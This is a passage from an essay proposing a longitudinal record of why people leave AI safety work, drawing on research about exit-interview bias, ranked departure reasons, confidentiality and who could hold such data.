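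Giacalone and colleagues asked 99 employees how they felt about twelve aspects of their jobs and how much of those feelings they would express in an exit interview, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). People with good feelings about their immediate supervisor averaged 4.26 on that subject, and people with bad feelings averaged 3.48. The employees were only predicting what they would say, but their answers suggest that exit interviews make workplaces look better than they are.

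In AI safety, the distortion could make a lower estimate of the risk seem either less or more common as a reason for leaving than it is. Someone whose estimate had fallen might leave for a malaria charity but cite family reasons, to avoid telling colleagues that their work matters less than they think. A person who left for a well-paid job at an AI company might claim a lower estimate because it sounds better than wanting the money.

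The choice of interviewer probably matters too. In König and colleagues' sample of German employees, 54 of the 67 who had an exit interview had it with their direct supervisor. Employees who had an interview felt more attached to their old employer and complained about it less than those who did not. The interview may have caused this, or friendlier employers may hold more interviews. Either way, an exit interview can be a way of parting on good terms, which makes it a poor setting for telling a manager that the organisation's purpose rests on a mistake.

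Even frank answers from leavers cannot show why people left unless researchers also ask those who stayed. *Evaluating Reasons for Nursing Turnover* (1981) compares exit interviews with a panel study of the same population of hospital nurses over one year. The panel study compared nurses who resigned with nurses who remained. The paper concludes that causal claims from the exit interviews alone were too simple and misleading, because the interviews had no earlier data and no comparison group. Suppose 30% of people leaving AI safety report that their estimate of AI risk has fallen. If 30% of stayers report the same, a lower estimate does not distinguish leavers from stayers. If only 5% of stayers do, a lower estimate is much more likely to have contributed to the departures.

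### What an exit record should contain

A useful record would therefore start when people enter the field and contain each person's yearly answers to the same questions, whether or not they ever leave.

| Part of the record | What the person supplies | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dated estimates | A probability on entry, each year and on leaving, always for the same outcome and end date, such as human extinction or permanent loss of control by 2100 | People repeat an old number to look consistent |
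| Ranked reasons | Up to five reasons for leaving, from a list that includes both a lower and a higher estimate of the risk | A respectable reason replaces the real one |
| The new job or cause | The date of the first serious conversation about it, and what the work involves | People date it from the formal offer, which came later |
| Follow-up | The same questions a year later, through a private email address | Fewer people answer, and the new job colours their memory |
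| Confidentiality | Consent to named uses, with results only for groups | A small group gives its members away |

The end date should stay fixed, because a question about "the next ten years" would cover a different period each time. The form should ask for both the person's hunch and the estimate they reach after considering other people's opinions.

Asking leavers to rank their reasons suits this purpose better than asking them to choose one. The General Medical Council's *Completing the picture report* found that doctors often left without one deciding factor. Doctors could rank up to five reasons, and the 13,158 respondents gave 6,455 different rankings. American teachers had to name one main reason, and the most common, retirement, accounted for only 16% of those who left voluntarily.

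The council's analysts summarised the rankings in two ways. They counted how many doctors had chosen each reason at any rank, and they also divided one vote per doctor among that doctor's reasons, in proportion to how many people had filled in each rank. If 100 people gave a first reason, 60 a second and 40 a third, a doctor with three reasons would give 50% of their vote to the first, 30% to the second and 20% to the third. Retirement looked more important by the second method than by the simple count.

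For departures from AI safety, a simple count of leavers who give a lower risk estimate as a reason is the better starting point, because the lower estimate needs to be only a partial cause. If leavers rank their reasons, the share who rank it anywhere is a high figure and the share who rank it first a low one. Neither figure shows whether a person would have left anyway, so the form should ask directly: "If your estimate had not changed, would you still have left this year?"

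Asking again after a year gives people time to stop depending on their old employer. A consultant quoted in Workforce's *Weighing the Truth of Exit Interviews* (2003) said that interviews a year later got much more honest answers, but the consultant's own organisation ran those interviews and the article gives no data. Later answers may differ because people feel freer to speak, or because they have since found an explanation that flatters them. The record should keep both answers and show where they differ. On the scale used earlier for individual cases, the first answer would be grade A evidence and the later one grade B.

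Confidentiality is hard to combine with follow-up. If the form were fully anonymous, nobody could link a person's estimates over time, so the holder would have to keep names and store them apart from the answers. Even averages can expose people: for example, if three people leave an organisation in a year and it publishes their average estimate, anyone who knows two of the answers can work out the third. The holder could avoid this by combining organisations or years until each group has, say, ten people.

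### Who could hold the record

Training programmes know who entered the field and when, and they could ask fellows for a personal email address and a first estimate of AI risk on the day they start. But programmes use their alumni's careers to attract funding and applicants, so they have a reason to count doubtful cases as people who stayed. Many may also lack the time. *Exit Interviews Use in Integrated Clinical Academic Training Programmes* (Darbyshire and Basheer, 2026) reports responses from 20 programmes in England and Wales that combine medical training with research. Four offered exit interviews to both of their main groups of trainees, and ten had no formal process. One exit form was mostly a checklist of tasks such as returning computer equipment. Darbyshire and Basheer name lack of time and the interviewer's power over the trainee as barriers, and suggest independent interviewers.

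Funders could require grant recipients to offer the form, and could pay for reminders. But if funders can read the answers, someone who may need another grant will be careful about saying that the funder's main cause is overrated. Funders might also start to judge programmes by how few people leave, which would give programmes a reason to discourage sensible departures or to stop asking about them.

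A survey team that has no grants to award or alumni to promote would probably get the frankest answers. The Forecasting Research Institute already surveys the same experts repeatedly and could add questions about past safety work and reasons for leaving. But such a team lacks a list of everyone who has done safety work. It may work best for programmes and employers to share contact details with each person's consent, for funders to pay for the survey, and for only the survey team to see individual answers.

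Organizations that record departures would all have to use the same form. NHSBSA's *ESR Exit Questionnaire* (2021), a presentation from an agency of Britain's National Health Service, reports that the exit questionnaire in the staff records system had "minimal uptake", that practice varied between hospital trusts, and that nobody could combine the results nationally. The agency revised the questions and linked them to those in the annual staff survey, so that answers from people who left could be compared with answers from people who stayed.

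Even a well-run record would include few cases at first. If the field has 1,100 people and 8% leave each year, the rate for American public school teachers, 88 people would leave annually. Suppose a tenth of them, about nine, leave after lowering their estimate of the risk. If 20% responded, the record would include about two of the nine, with a 13% chance of including none. If 80% responded, it would include about seven, and it would still take several years to collect enough cases to compare people who went to build AI with people who moved to other causes.
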